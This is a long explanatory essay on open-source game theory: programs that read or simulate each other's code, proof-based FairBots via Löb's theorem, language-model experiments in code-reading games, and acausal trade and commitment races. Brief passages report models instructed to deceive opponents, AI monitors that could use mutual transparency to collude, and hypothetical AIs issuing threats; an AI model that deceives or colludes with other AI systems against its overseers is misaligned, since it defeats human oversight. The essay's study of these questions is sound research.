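Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem showing that these programs can sustain any payoffs the players could reach with a shared random signal, as long as each player gets more than her minmax payoff. This includes the average of 1.5 each that players of the Battle of the Sexes can get with a public coin. Tennenholtz's theorem doesn't cover this outcome because his programs had no shared signal. The new programs also don't depend on each other's exact text.

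### When the random numbers are private

If each program has its own random numbers, simulation can no longer sustain every outcome that copy-checking can. Cooper and colleagues show this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces to divide. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. At most two can defect successfully, in which case each defector gets 14 and everyone else gets nothing. Pirates can also hire lawyers. If two do, everyone gets 9, but one lawyer can't stop a defector.

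With shared random numbers, two pirates who see the third defect in a simulation can both hire lawyers. With private ones, they may not see the same thing. Suppose the first pirate defects whenever her own random number is below three quarters. Each of the others detects this with probability at most three quarters, independently of the other. They both hire lawyers with probability at most 9/16, and she then gets 9. In the remaining 7/16 of cases, she gets 14 if she defects and 10 if she cooperates, or 13 on average. Her expected payoff is

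(9/16) × 9 + (7/16) × 13 = 10.75,

which is more than she gets by cooperating. If the others punish her by defecting instead, she still expects about 10.66.

Cooper and colleagues prove that the same problem affects every program that uses the others' code only by running it, provided no program runs forever as a punishment. Copy-checking programs could sustain cooperation among the pirates, because they would all detect a changed text. In this game, gaining robustness to small differences in code therefore means losing a cooperative outcome.

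Private random numbers are enough when each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. The donation game and the game in which Alice can punish Bob or Carol both have this form. In the second game, if Bob defects with probability q, he gains 5q. Alice and Carol each detect this with probability about q(1 − ε), and each then takes 3 from him, so he loses 6q(1 − ε). Cooperation is an equilibrium if ε is below one sixth. It doesn't matter whether Alice and Carol detect him on the same occasions, because their punishments add up.

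Simulating an opponent more than once can also help. In one of Cooper and colleagues' trust games, the first player has $3 and can keep it or send it to the second player, who receives double. The second player can then keep all $6 or return $4. Suppose he keeps everything with probability q, and the first player sends the money only if a simulation shows him returning $4. His expected payoff is (1 − q)(2 + 4q), which is $2.25 at q = 0.25 and only $2 if he always returns $4. If she runs two independent simulations and requires both to return $4, his expected payoff is (1 − q)²(2 + 4q), which is highest at q = 0. The second simulation is practical because his program always returns $4 and never needs to simulate hers.

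### Simulating both players together

Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, move the simulation out of the players' programs and into a device. Before two AI agents play, the device shows both of them a simulation of their own encounter. The simulated agents first see a simulation too, and so on, but each time the device has some chance, say 1 percent, of refusing to run another. The agents at the bottom have to act without seeing a simulation. Those at each level above see everything that happened below them before they choose. Only the real agents' choices affect the payoffs.

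If the device ran a single simulation with no further simulation inside it, the agents would not cooperate. Agents who had watched a simulation would know that they were real and that nobody would see their choice before acting themselves, so they would defect. With recursive simulation, an agent who has seen five simulations may be real or may be inside a sixth. If the chance of refusal is 1 percent, so is the chance that the agent is real.

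Suppose both agents in the donation game cooperate unless they have seen a defection. If an agent is real, defecting earns it an extra 1. If it is in a simulation, its defection makes the agents above it defect too, and the real agent gets 0 instead of 2. With a 0.01 probability of being real, defecting changes the expected payoff by 0.01 × 1 − 0.99 × 2 = −1.97, so the agent cooperates.

Kovarik and colleagues prove that the setting is equivalent to an infinitely repeated game with discounting, with the deepest simulation as the first round. The folk theorems for repeated games therefore apply, including those that allow undesirable outcomes. For example, one agent could insist that whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten, it defects while the other cooperates, and it could punish any refusal. If the device can run only a limited number of simulations, the setting is equivalent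 to a finitely repeated game. The method also requires simulations that the agents can't distinguish from reality.

### Language models as programmers

People wrote the programs in the early tournaments and often had little success using the opponent's code. *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* reports that the three highest scorers among 21 entries ignored the opponent's code and acted at random. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models could do better.

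Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first measured how well models predict behaviour by reading code. The benchmark has 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and a model has to say whether each one would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent who always cooperates. The most accurate model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time with comments and class names removed, and 84 percent with every other name in the code also replaced by a meaningless string. Strategies that randomize were harder to classify.

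That level of accuracy could be enough to support cooperation. Suppose one player in the donation game forecasts the other's action and copies it, so that their actions match whenever her forecast is right. As with Meulemans and colleagues' embedded agent, cooperating then gives the other player a higher expected payoff if a match is more than two thirds likely whichever action he takes. But the benchmark doesn't test mutual prediction, because the opponent in every question is a fixed program that always cooperates. Anyone could find the answer by running the strategy for ten rounds, as Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did to check the models.

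In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each of ten independent runs had ten stages, and at each stage the programs played ten rounds of a game. Every program received its opponent's code as input, and the models could read the previous stage's code before writing a new program. Some models were told only to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid collecting coins and lose points when someone else takes a coin of their colour.

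The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models soon wrote simpler programs, similar to tit for tat, that needed only the history of play. The deceptive models tried to exploit their opponents more often but did not earn much more than those opponents. One of their programs for the Coin Game listed its own possible moves, simulated a greedy reply to each, and chose the best move. This is a simulation of depth 1 with an assumed opponent.

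Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to calculate which kinds of model would spread in a population where higher earners become more common. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximizers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative models and a population of deceptive ones were both stable. These results come from one model and two games, and the training data may well have included discussions of tit for tat. Over ten rounds, programs can also reward and punish each other without reading any code, so the experiment provides little evidence about cooperation in a single encounter.

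Other work uses language models to respond to an opponent's code. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), the model's prompt contains the opponents' programs, or a summary if there are too many, and the model writes a program intended as a best response. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) treats models as "approximate interpreters" that judge what an opponent's code means without running it or proving anything about it. This approximate reading always terminates, but it can be wrong, and an opponent who knows how the model reads code may be able to mislead it.

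Real agents may not see each other's full code. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) model this by giving each program a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be. The distribution can identify the opponent exactly, reveal nothing, or give partial information, such as which company built the opponent. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium and led evolving populations to cooperate more. Duclaux and colleagues regard this as a possible danger because AI systems meant to check each other could use the same information to collude.

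## Predicting another program by proof

A program can sometimes establish what its opponent will do without running it. If the opponent's code contains no loops and every path through it ends with "cooperate", a short argument from the text shows that it always cooperates. Such arguments can be written as formal proofs, in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. A program can check these proofs mechanically, so it can look for one by trying every possible text in order of length.

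*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) used this idea to define a proof-based FairBot, which cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. The proofs use Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. PA can describe programs and proofs by encoding their texts as numbers.

Against a program that always cooperates, FairBot finds a short proof of cooperation and cooperates, so both players get 2. Against one that always defects, no such proof exists as long as PA proves only true statements, so FairBot defects and both get 0. For the same reason, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. The ε-grounded FairBot can, because it sometimes cooperates without simulating its opponent.

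### Löb's theorem

Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, report asking a total of about 100 computer science students and faculty what two FairBots would do. After about five minutes of discussion, around 95 percent predicted that the searches would find nothing and the programs would defect.

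Write PA ⊢ φ if PA proves a statement φ, and let □φ be the arithmetical statement that PA proves φ. Löb's theorem is

if PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), then PA ⊢ φ.

If PA proves that the existence of a PA proof of φ implies φ, then PA proves φ. This condition is hard to meet because PA can't generally prove that its own proofs are reliable. For example, if PA could prove that a PA proof of 0 = 1 implies 0 = 1, it would also prove 0 = 1.

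FairBots meet the condition because they act on the proofs they find. Suppose two programmers write FairBots in different languages. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second FairBot cooperates with the first.

1. If PA proves B, the first FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so □B → A. Similarly, □A → B. PA can prove both implications from the programs' code.
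2. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can derive A and B separately. So □(A and B) implies both □A and □B.
3. Together, these steps give PA ⊢ (□(A and B) → (A and B)).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".
5. Each FairBot therefore finds the proof it is looking for, and both cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem avoids an endless regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. Assume PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), and let Ψ be a sentence equivalent to "if PA proves Ψ, then φ".

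1. Suppose PA proves Ψ. It then also proves that it proves Ψ, and combining the two gives a proof of φ.
2. By assumption, φ is true if PA proves it. So if PA proves Ψ, then φ.
3. That is exactly what Ψ states, and PA can carry out steps 1 and 2 itself, so PA proves Ψ.
4. By step 1, PA therefore proves φ.

Cooperation between FairBots is self-fulfilling because they act on proofs of cooperation, even though mutual defection may seem equally consistent with their rules. Critch and colleagues also studied an agent that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two copies of this agent with large enough search limits defect against each other, although its rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. They act on proofs of defection, which makes defection self-fulfilling by the same argument.

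Duclaux and colleagues analyzed FairBot playing against its mirror image, the same program with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped. In their proof system, making this swap throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The two programs' proof searches therefore succeed or fail together, so the programs take opposite actions. Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, it defects and its mirror image cooperates.

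### Why the halting problem doesn't prevent this

A proof search with no length limit never ends if no proof exists. Barasz and colleagues therefore treat their agents as logical formulas, and note that a practical version would check only proofs up to some maximum length. FairBotₖ, the version with a limit of k symbols, always halts because there are finitely many texts up to that length.

No program can decide, for every opponent, whether that opponent will cooperate, but FairBotₖ can choose its move without deciding this. If it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate, its prediction is correct. Otherwise, it defects without making a prediction, even though the opponent might have cooperated.

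One such opponent is a contrarian, C, which runs FairBotₖ on C's own text and does the opposite. If FairBotₖ found a proof that C cooperates, it would cooperate, C would defect, and the proof would be wrong. So FairBotₖ finds no such proof and defects, and C cooperates. PA does prove that C cooperates, because a record of the finished run can be turned into a proof, but every such proof is longer than k symbols. By cooperating, C gets 1 less than if it had also defected, and FairBotₖ gets 3.

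### PrudentBot, and outcomes a program can calculate

FairBot gets 2 from an unconditional cooperator, although it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to correct this. It cooperates if both of these conditions hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against a program that always defects.

PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs it to recognize opponents like FairBot, which defect only when a proof search fails. An inconsistent system would prove everything, so showing that a proof search in PA fails requires assuming that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

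Barasz and colleagues suggest that it is acceptable to take advantage of an unconditional cooperator. They compare such a cooperator to a cold virus that could have mutated into something worse but didn't, since nobody thinks they should repay the virus by infecting their friends.

FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents. A modal agent's action depends only on what can be proved about how its opponent acts towards it and towards simpler modal agents. Although no program can predict every program, a program can calculate what any two modal agents do to each other, for example by working in stages.

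1. At stage 0, treat every statement as provable.
2. At each later stage, treat a statement as provable in PA if it held at every earlier stage, and as provable in PA+1 if it held at every earlier stage except stage 0.
3. Work out both agents' actions at each stage. They eventually stop changing, and the final actions are the real ones.

| First agent and opponent | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 onwards |
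|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot, against always cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| FairBot, against always defect | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| FairBot, against FairBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| PrudentBot, against always cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |
| PrudentBot, against always defect | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Defect |
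| PrudentBot, against FairBot or PrudentBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |

The table gives the first agent's action. PrudentBot's second condition fails against an unconditional cooperator from stage 2 onwards, because the opponent cooperated with the defector at stage 1.

PrudentBot has to check how its opponent acts toward a third program in order to cooperate with FairBot but defect against the unconditional cooperator. Barasz and colleagues prove that if a modal agent checks only how its opponent acts toward it, and provably cooperates with FairBot, it also cooperates with the unconditional cooperator.

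Like Canning's restricted domains, this class of agents makes prediction possible by excluding some opponents. Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves are not modal agents, because they respond to an opponent's text instead of its behaviour. Even within the class, no agent does best against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues describe a TrollBot that cooperates only with agents that provably cooperate with the unconditional defector, so it defects against PrudentBot, which does not cooperate with that defector.

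### Proofs of limited length

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves that cooperation still occurs when the searches are finite. Let p(k) be a statement about k, such as "FairBotₖ cooperates with a copy of itself". Suppose the proof system proves that, for every k, p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) symbols. Then, if f grows fast enough, the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. For two copies of FairBotₖ, f(k) = k.

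The argument works because its length grows slowly as k increases. One general proof covers every k above the threshold, and applying it to a particular k mainly requires writing that number, which takes about log₂ k binary digits (40 for a trillion). For example, if the whole argument took 1,000,000 + 1,000 log₂ k symbols, a limit of k = 1,000,000 would be too small, but k = 2,000,000 would be enough.

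The system must also be able to verify its own proofs using reasonably short proofs. Let E(n) be the number of symbols needed to prove that an n-symbol proof exists. Critch's theorem requires f(k) to grow faster than E(c log k) for any constant c. Critch expected E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in practical systems. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound for their system, a polynomial of degree 16. This bound is sufficient, but even if constant factors are ignored, (log₂ k)¹⁶ stays below k only once k passes about 3 × 10³². The true E(n) may be much smaller. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists finding an explicit threshold for FairBotₖ as an open problem.

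Critch's result also covers programs with different code and different limits on proof length, as long as each program cooperates whenever it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and allows longer proofs for opponents with longer code. Any two such programs cooperate if both limits are large enough.

Searching for a proof can take far longer than reading it. With 100 possible symbols, there are 10¹⁰⁰ texts of length 50. Critch and colleagues respond that the order of the search doesn't affect the theorem. If both programs try the proof of mutual cooperation first, they finish almost at once. But someone has to find that proof and adapt it to the programs' code.

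PrudentBot is harder to limit in this way because, as with the contrarian, proving that a search failed can take more symbols than the search allowed. When Duclaux and colleagues gave both of PrudentBot's checks the same limit, they could not determine whether two copies cooperate. The answer depends on whether a proof system can prove in about n symbols that it has no contradiction of length n, which is an open problem. A much larger limit for the second check could replace PA+1, but would make the search even slower.

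### Matching Pennies

Two players can't both win at Matching Pennies by proving what the other will play. Suppose Alice, who wins if the choices match, looks for a proof of what Bob will play and plays the same side. Bob looks for a proof of what she will play and plays the other side. A player who finds no proof plays a default choice.

If both found proofs, Alice would play the side X that she had proved Bob would play, and Bob would play the opposite of the side Y that he had proved Alice would play. The proof system can verify both finished runs, so it would prove that Alice plays both X and Y, and that Bob plays both X and the opposite of Y. If the system is consistent, the first result requires X and Y to be the same side and the second requires them to be different, which is impossible. At least one player must therefore find no proof and fall back on a default.

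Using different proof systems doesn't help, because a consistent system that can verify finished runs never proves a false statement about what a halting program plays. Both predictions would therefore have to be right.

The stage method shows who wins if the searches are unlimited. In this table, Alice always checks for a proof of heads before checking for a proof of tails.

| Alice's default | Bob's default | Winner if Bob asks about heads first | Winner if Bob asks about tails first |
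|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | Alice, by luck | Bob, by proof |
| Heads | Tails | Alice, by proof | Bob, by proof |
| Tails | Heads | Bob, by luck | Bob, by luck |
| Tails | Tails | Alice, by proof | Alice, by luck |

The order of the questions decides which player has the advantage, even though it matters only at stage 0, when every statement counts as provable. If the proof searches are limited, a player with enough extra time can still win by simulating the other's program.

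### What each method requires

Two FairBots can cooperate without using the same proof system. Barasz and colleagues require only that both systems prove the theorems of a common core in which the Löb argument works. A FairBot that uses PA+1 can even cooperate with one that uses PA plus the axiom that PA is *inconsistent*. However, each program needs a correct formal description of how the other's programming language works.

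Each program also needs its opponent's code to be clear enough to reason about. Critch and colleagues point out that FairBotₖ rewards only legible cooperation, so it defects against an opponent that would cooperate but whose code is too tangled for FairBotₖ to prove this. A simulator can run the same code without proving anything about it.

| | ε-grounded simulation | Proof search with limit k |
|---|---|---|
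| What ends the process | A random draw | The length limit |
| Opponent runs forever | Usually runs forever too | Defects |
| Opponent always defects | Cooperates with probability ε | Defects |
| Opponent cooperates, but its code is obscure | Cooperates | May defect |

The two kinds of FairBot can also cooperate with each other. If there is a proof that the ε-grounded FairBot always cooperates with FairBotₖ, then FairBotₖ cooperates. The ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates immediately or copies FairBotₖ, so it cooperates too. The existence of the proof would therefore make its conclusion true, and for large enough k the bounded version of Löb's theorem applies. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) discusses the compatibility of such programs.

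Critch and colleagues extended the proof method to programs that randomize. Suppose each program cooperates with probability 0.9 if it proves that the other cooperates with at least that probability. If the limits on their proof searches are large enough, both cooperate at least 80 percent of the time, or 81 percent if their random draws are independent.

Duclaux and colleagues tested the effects of transparency using eight programs and the payoffs of the donation game. When programs could read each other's full code, every simulated population in which higher earners became more common ended in full cooperation. This result assumed that searches fail where the theory leaves their outcome open. When those searches were assumed to succeed instead, 95.9 percent of the populations ended in full cooperation. With partial information, programs that required 80 percent confidence before cooperating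 could sustain full cooperation only if a signal based on behaviour removed at least 48 percent of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

The behavior of proof-based programs is easy to misjudge. Critch and colleagues described a program that defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and claimed that it would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a large enough limit on its proof search, it defects against everyone. The proof is self-fulfilling because finding it makes the program defect, which makes "I cooperate" false and the conditional true whatever the opponent does. Duclaux and colleagues checked their results with the proof assistant Lean, in about 159,000 lines of code, but did not run the programs' proof searches, which they considered impractical.

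Barasz and colleagues called their setting artificial because it assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and perhaps impractically long computations. They did not claim that intelligent agents will cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Levine notes that an agent may also need some degree of confidence about an unfamiliar program before it finds a proof, and suggests logical inductors for this.

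Games with more than one good outcome, such as the Battle of the Sexes, present another difficulty. Barasz and colleagues found that extending FairBot and PrudentBot to other games leads to coordination and bargaining problems, which their method doesn't solve.

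## Whether the limits defeat acausal trade

Programs that simulate each other or reason by proof start with each other's code, which agents in an acausal trade usually lack. *Acausal trade*, an article on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, describes agents who each work out what the other would want and do it, expecting the other to do the same. The agents may be unable to communicate or affect each other, and may have no direct evidence that the other exists.

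In the article's example, agent T values time and agent S values space. T is in a universe with plenty of space, S is in one with plenty of time, and the two universes never interact. T can use some of its resources for its own purposes and gain 1, or use them for S's purposes, which S values at 3. S has the same choice in reverse. This is the donation game, so both agents do better if each serves the other. But neither can reward the other, punish it or find out what it did. T therefore has a reason to help only if S's choice depends on a prediction of T's.

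The idea of acausal trade grew out of work on the Prisoner's Dilemma. In 1983, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed "superrationality", in which players who know that they reason alike choose as if they were choosing for everyone. In one of his games, twenty players who can't communicate may each ask for a billion dollars, and a player gets it only if nobody else asks. If all of them reason alike, each should ask with probability 1/20, so there is a 38 percent chance that exactly one asks. Gary Drescher later developed the argument for agents similar enough to infer each other's behaviour from their own.

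The LessWrong article goes further by not requiring traders to be similar or share any goals. *Gems from the Wiki* credits Joshua Fox with most of the work on it. The EA Forum's *Acausal trade* dates his article to 2012 and calls such trade a speculative form of cooperation.

Armstrong (2019), in *"Fully" acausal trade*, distinguishes a copy of you in the next room from a copy in another universe. You will interact with the first after you have both decided, but never with the second, and he calls only the second case "fully" acausal. The difference matters to him because a method he devised for preventing acausal trade works only when the agents never interact. Daniel Kokotajlo replied in a comment that the underlying phenomenon seems the same in both cases.

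### The computability objection

The limits on mutual prediction suggest a short argument against acausal trade.

1. Acausal trade requires each agent to predict what the other will do.
2. Each agent acts on its prediction, so each prediction depends on the other.
3. Two agents can't both predict each other perfectly.
4. Therefore, acausal trade is impossible.

Heinen (2022) makes a related argument in *Universes Out of Sync*, published in an undergraduate philosophy journal. He replies to the blogger Scott Alexander, who imagined superintelligent AIs in separate universes simulating each other and holding the same negotiation in parallel. Heinen argues that this fails whether or not the simulations are perfect.

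He reasons that a perfect simulation of a universe would itself be a real universe, and that because real universes can't communicate, an AI couldn't observe a simulation it was running. But Alexander assumed only that *separate* universes can't communicate. A universe running on an AI's own computer is connected to that AI, however closely it resembles a distant one.

Heinen's case against imperfect simulations is stronger. Heinen argues that "even a slight deviation from perfection" would put a simulation "out of sync" with its original, and that the differences would grow without the AI running it being able to detect them. A simpler AI would also fall behind when it simulated a more complex one. The AIs would need to agree on a limit to their complexity, but they could do that only through acausal trade.

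These limits are a serious problem for anyone who wants to reproduce the whole history of another universe, but a trader needs to predict much less, perhaps only whether its partner would return a favour. Such a prediction may not require a full simulation, just as anyone can predict that a working calculator will show 4 for 2 + 2 without simulating its circuits.

### One partner, who may want to be predicted

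The theorems about prediction don't show that acausal trade is impossible. The contrarian proof shows that every predictor fails on some agent, but a trade requires only one pair of agents that can predict each other well enough, such as two FairBots. The proof does mean that no program can recognize every willing partner, so an agent that helps only partners it can predict will miss some trades.

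A trader who intends to cooperate also wants its partner to foresee this, unlike the contrarian, who wants to falsify the prediction. In Matching Pennies, the players' predictions can't both be correct if each acts on its prediction to win, but two traders can both be correct in predicting that the other will cooperate.

However, traders' interests aren't identical, because each would do best by defecting while the other cooperates. One objection discussed in the LessWrong article is that an agent could back out at the last moment. The article's reply is that a sufficiently intelligent partner would predict this too. That depends on the partner's ability, since an agent that can outthink its partner might look cooperative and still defect.

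### How accurate the predictions must be

Perfect prediction is unnecessary. Suppose your partner in the donation game cooperates with probability r if you cooperate and with probability s if you defect. You expect 3r − 1 from cooperating and 3s from defecting, so cooperating is better when

3(r − s) > 1.

If your partner's action matches yours with probability q whichever action you choose, the condition becomes 3(2q − 1) > 1, so q must be above 2/3, as it was for Meulemans and colleagues' embedded agent.

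The threshold falls as favours become more valuable to the recipient, and rises if your partner may not exist. In the table, doing a favour lowers your payoff by 1, whether or not your partner exists.

| Value of a favour to the recipient | Required q if the partner exists | Required q if the partner has a 50% chance of existing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | above 0.75 | No q is high enough |
| 3 | above 0.667 | above 0.833 |
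| 10 | above 0.55 | above 0.6 |
| 100 | above 0.505 | above 0.51 |

Each agent's reason to cooperate depends on how well the other predicts. Suppose T and S each copy the action they predict, and T is right 99 percent of the time but S only 60 percent. S has a good reason to cooperate, because T will probably predict this and cooperate too. T does not have a good reason, because 3(2 × 0.6 − 1) is only 0.6.

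Errors can also accumulate when simulations contain further simulations, as Heinen feared. Take two ε-grounded FairBots that cooperate outright 5 percent of the time, and suppose that each misreads the result of its simulation 10 percent of the time. Each then cooperates with a probability p that satisfies

p = 0.05 + 0.95(0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)),

which gives p ≈ 0.60, compared with 1 if they made no errors. If they cooperate outright 30 percent of the time, the chains of simulations are shorter and p rises to about 0.84. Imperfect simulation therefore makes cooperation less common without making it impossible.

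### Which decision theories accept the calculation

The derivation of the accuracy threshold uses your choice as evidence about your partner's. Causal decision theory rejects this step because it evaluates a choice only by what it causes. Nothing you do affects a partner in another universe, so under causal decision theory you assign the same probability to your partner cooperating whether you cooperate or defect. Then r equals s, and defecting earns 1 more than cooperating.

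The calculation is valid under evidential decision theory, which evaluates each action by what you should expect if you take it. It is also valid under functional and updateless decision theory when the match arises because your partner has predicted your decision procedure or uses the same one. Both theories evaluate a choice as the output of a procedure that may also determine what copies and predictors do.

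Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, finds the arguments against causal decision theory more convincing, but reports that many philosophers disagree. The usual test case is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put a large prize in a closed box only if it expected you to leave behind a second box containing a smaller prize. In a survey of professional philosophers, about 30 percent said they would take both boxes, as causal decision theory recommends, and about 20 percent said they would take only the closed one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to choose both.

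One objection to using choices as evidence involves an imaginary study of chewing gum. In the study, 90 percent of gum-chewers die young of throat abscesses, compared with 10 percent of other people. But a gene causes both the abscesses and the urge to chew, and among people with the gene, chewing reduces deaths from 99 to 89 percent. Avoiding gum would therefore be foolish, even though chewing it is evidence that you have the gene. Oesterheld replies that similar reasoners' choices match for a different reason, which is that they follow similar decision procedures. Some decision theories recommend both chewing the gum and cooperating with a similar reasoner.

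Causal decision theorists can accept some related arrangements. If a machine will copy you tonight and make you play the donation game against your copy tomorrow, you can commit now to cooperating, which causes your copy to cooperate. This doesn't help with partners who already exist.

You might also suspect that you are your partner's simulation of you, in which case your choice does cause your partner's. If the probability of this is h, and you care about the real agent's payoff, cooperating changes that agent's expected payoff by 3h − (1 − h), which is positive when h is above one quarter. A commenter on *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* counts such cases as a form of acausal trade.

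A sceptic in the same discussion argues that "we can't be very sure that acausal trade is even a thing", because nobody has a formal decision theory without serious flaws. Another participant answers that people can be confident that murder is wrong without having solved ethics. The comparison is weak because most people agree that murder is wrong, while experts on Newcomb's problem disagree about the step that acausal trade requires.

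Agents that accept the calculation aren't necessarily generous, either. *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, by the researcher Nate Soares, calls it a common confusion to think that agents using functional or updateless decision theory are friendly to one another. Such agents would still defect in the donation game against a partner whose choice didn't depend on theirs.

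### What distant agents don't know

A better objection is that distant agents have no way to establish that their predictions are accurate enough. Methods for learning and calibration need a long record of outcomes, and agents who never interact have no such record. Meulemans and colleagues' agents could keep a false belief about how others would have reacted, and so could traders in separate universes. Distant agents also have no reason to believe that they share a reflective oracle.

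They also don't have each other's source code. Suppose T knows that S is one of 1,000 equally likely programs, and that 300 of these would cooperate if and only if T does. The rest act the same way whatever T does. T's cooperation then raises the probability that S cooperates by 0.3, so T's expected gain is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, which is less than the 1 it gives up by cooperating. With 334 such programs, cooperating would just be worthwhile. In practice, T would also have to estimate these numbers without ever observing an agent from another universe.

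Differences in computing power make acausal trade harder. A powerful agent may be able to simulate a weak one, but the weak one may be unable to predict the powerful one's choice, which removes the powerful agent's reason to cooperate. According to the LessWrong article, the weaker side must also be able to do something the stronger one values.

The sceptic in the simulation discussion also objects that there may be too many civilizations to simulate. A civilization could simulate a sample and use the statistics to decide how generous to be. Others could then benefit from its generosity without giving anything, and trade might break down. Free-riding can lead to more free-riding, because when there are fewer contributors, each gets less in return and has less reason to give.

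One commenter replies that if every civilization simulates a million others, each is simulated a million times on average. A civilization could then reward only those it sees being generous to the civilizations they simulate in turn. The commenter leaves open whether civilizations could reach such an equilibrium.

Even agents that predict each other well have to choose among many possible bargains. A commenter on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* describes acausal trade as coordination, in which agents in different places each carry out their part of a shared policy. Updateless reasoning can use existing coordination well, but it doesn't explain how strangers establish it. Canning's players had the same difficulty because they could act rationally only if their algorithms were already compatible.

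### The incentive to commit first

An agent may also prefer not to predict its partner. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes agents that choose entirely by expected consequences as both bullies, because they make threats they expect to work, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by throwing her steering wheel out the window where the other can see it.

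Suppose two agents can share 10 units if they agree on a division. Each can think about the other first or immediately commit to demanding 9. If only one commits, the other predicts this and accepts 1. If neither commits, they get 5 each, and if both do, they get nothing. Let z be the probability that the other agent commits. Committing yields an expected 9(1 − z) units and waiting yields z + 5(1 − z), so committing is better whenever z is below 0.8. In the symmetric equilibrium, each agent commits with probability 0.8 and expects only 1.8 units.

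For Kokotajlo, "first" in this race refers to the order in which agents learn about each other and make commitments, not to clock time. An agent can therefore be too late if, before committing itself, it works out what an agent in another universe has committed to. He expects acausal bargaining to make the problem worse, because other agents can respond to an agent's reasoning, which makes bluffing impossible and rewards early commitment.

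Hasty commitments can conflict even when both agents mean to be fair. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each commit to punishing unfair demands but use different standards of fairness. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

Suppose B can gain 10 as long as A gains no more than 5, and each further unit for A reduces B's gain by 2. The Nash solution gives A 5 and B 10. Each could gain at most 10, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each of them 6⅔. If A insists on 6⅔ and B insists on 10, no division satisfies both. In Kokotajlo's story, the AIs meet many years later and go to war.

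He presents these claims tentatively and isn't certain that the problem is large. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that an agent could resist a distant agent's influence by making its own commitment before simulating that agent. Its author found a potentially fatal flaw within days and now claims only that the proposal might stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster. The proposal would in any case give up some of the mutual prediction that makes trade possible, because if both agents commit before considering each other, neither commitment can depend on what the other agent would do.

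### Cooperation without detailed prediction

Oesterheld avoids some of these problems by having agents rely on similarity instead of simulating or identifying particular partners. Each agent reasons that if it decides to help agents with other values, others who think similarly probably do the same. In *Invitation to comment on a draft on multiverse-wide cooperation*, he adds that they don't have to check whether anyone helped them, just as you don't have to check on an exact copy in a Prisoner's Dilemma. They may also help agents that can't help them in return, because the benefit can come from others in a similar position.

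Oesterheld adapts another of Hofstadter's games. Twenty people each choose between giving $2 to every other participant and keeping $5. If all of them give, each gets $38, and if all keep the money, each gets $5. If your giving is evidence that raises the probability of each other person giving by d, you can expect $38 × d more from the others when you give, so giving is better when d is above about 13 percent. With more participants, a much weaker connection between their choices is enough. Oesterheld suggests that in a very large universe, a billion agents might each be 1 percent more likely to cooperate if you do, which would mean ten million more cooperators.

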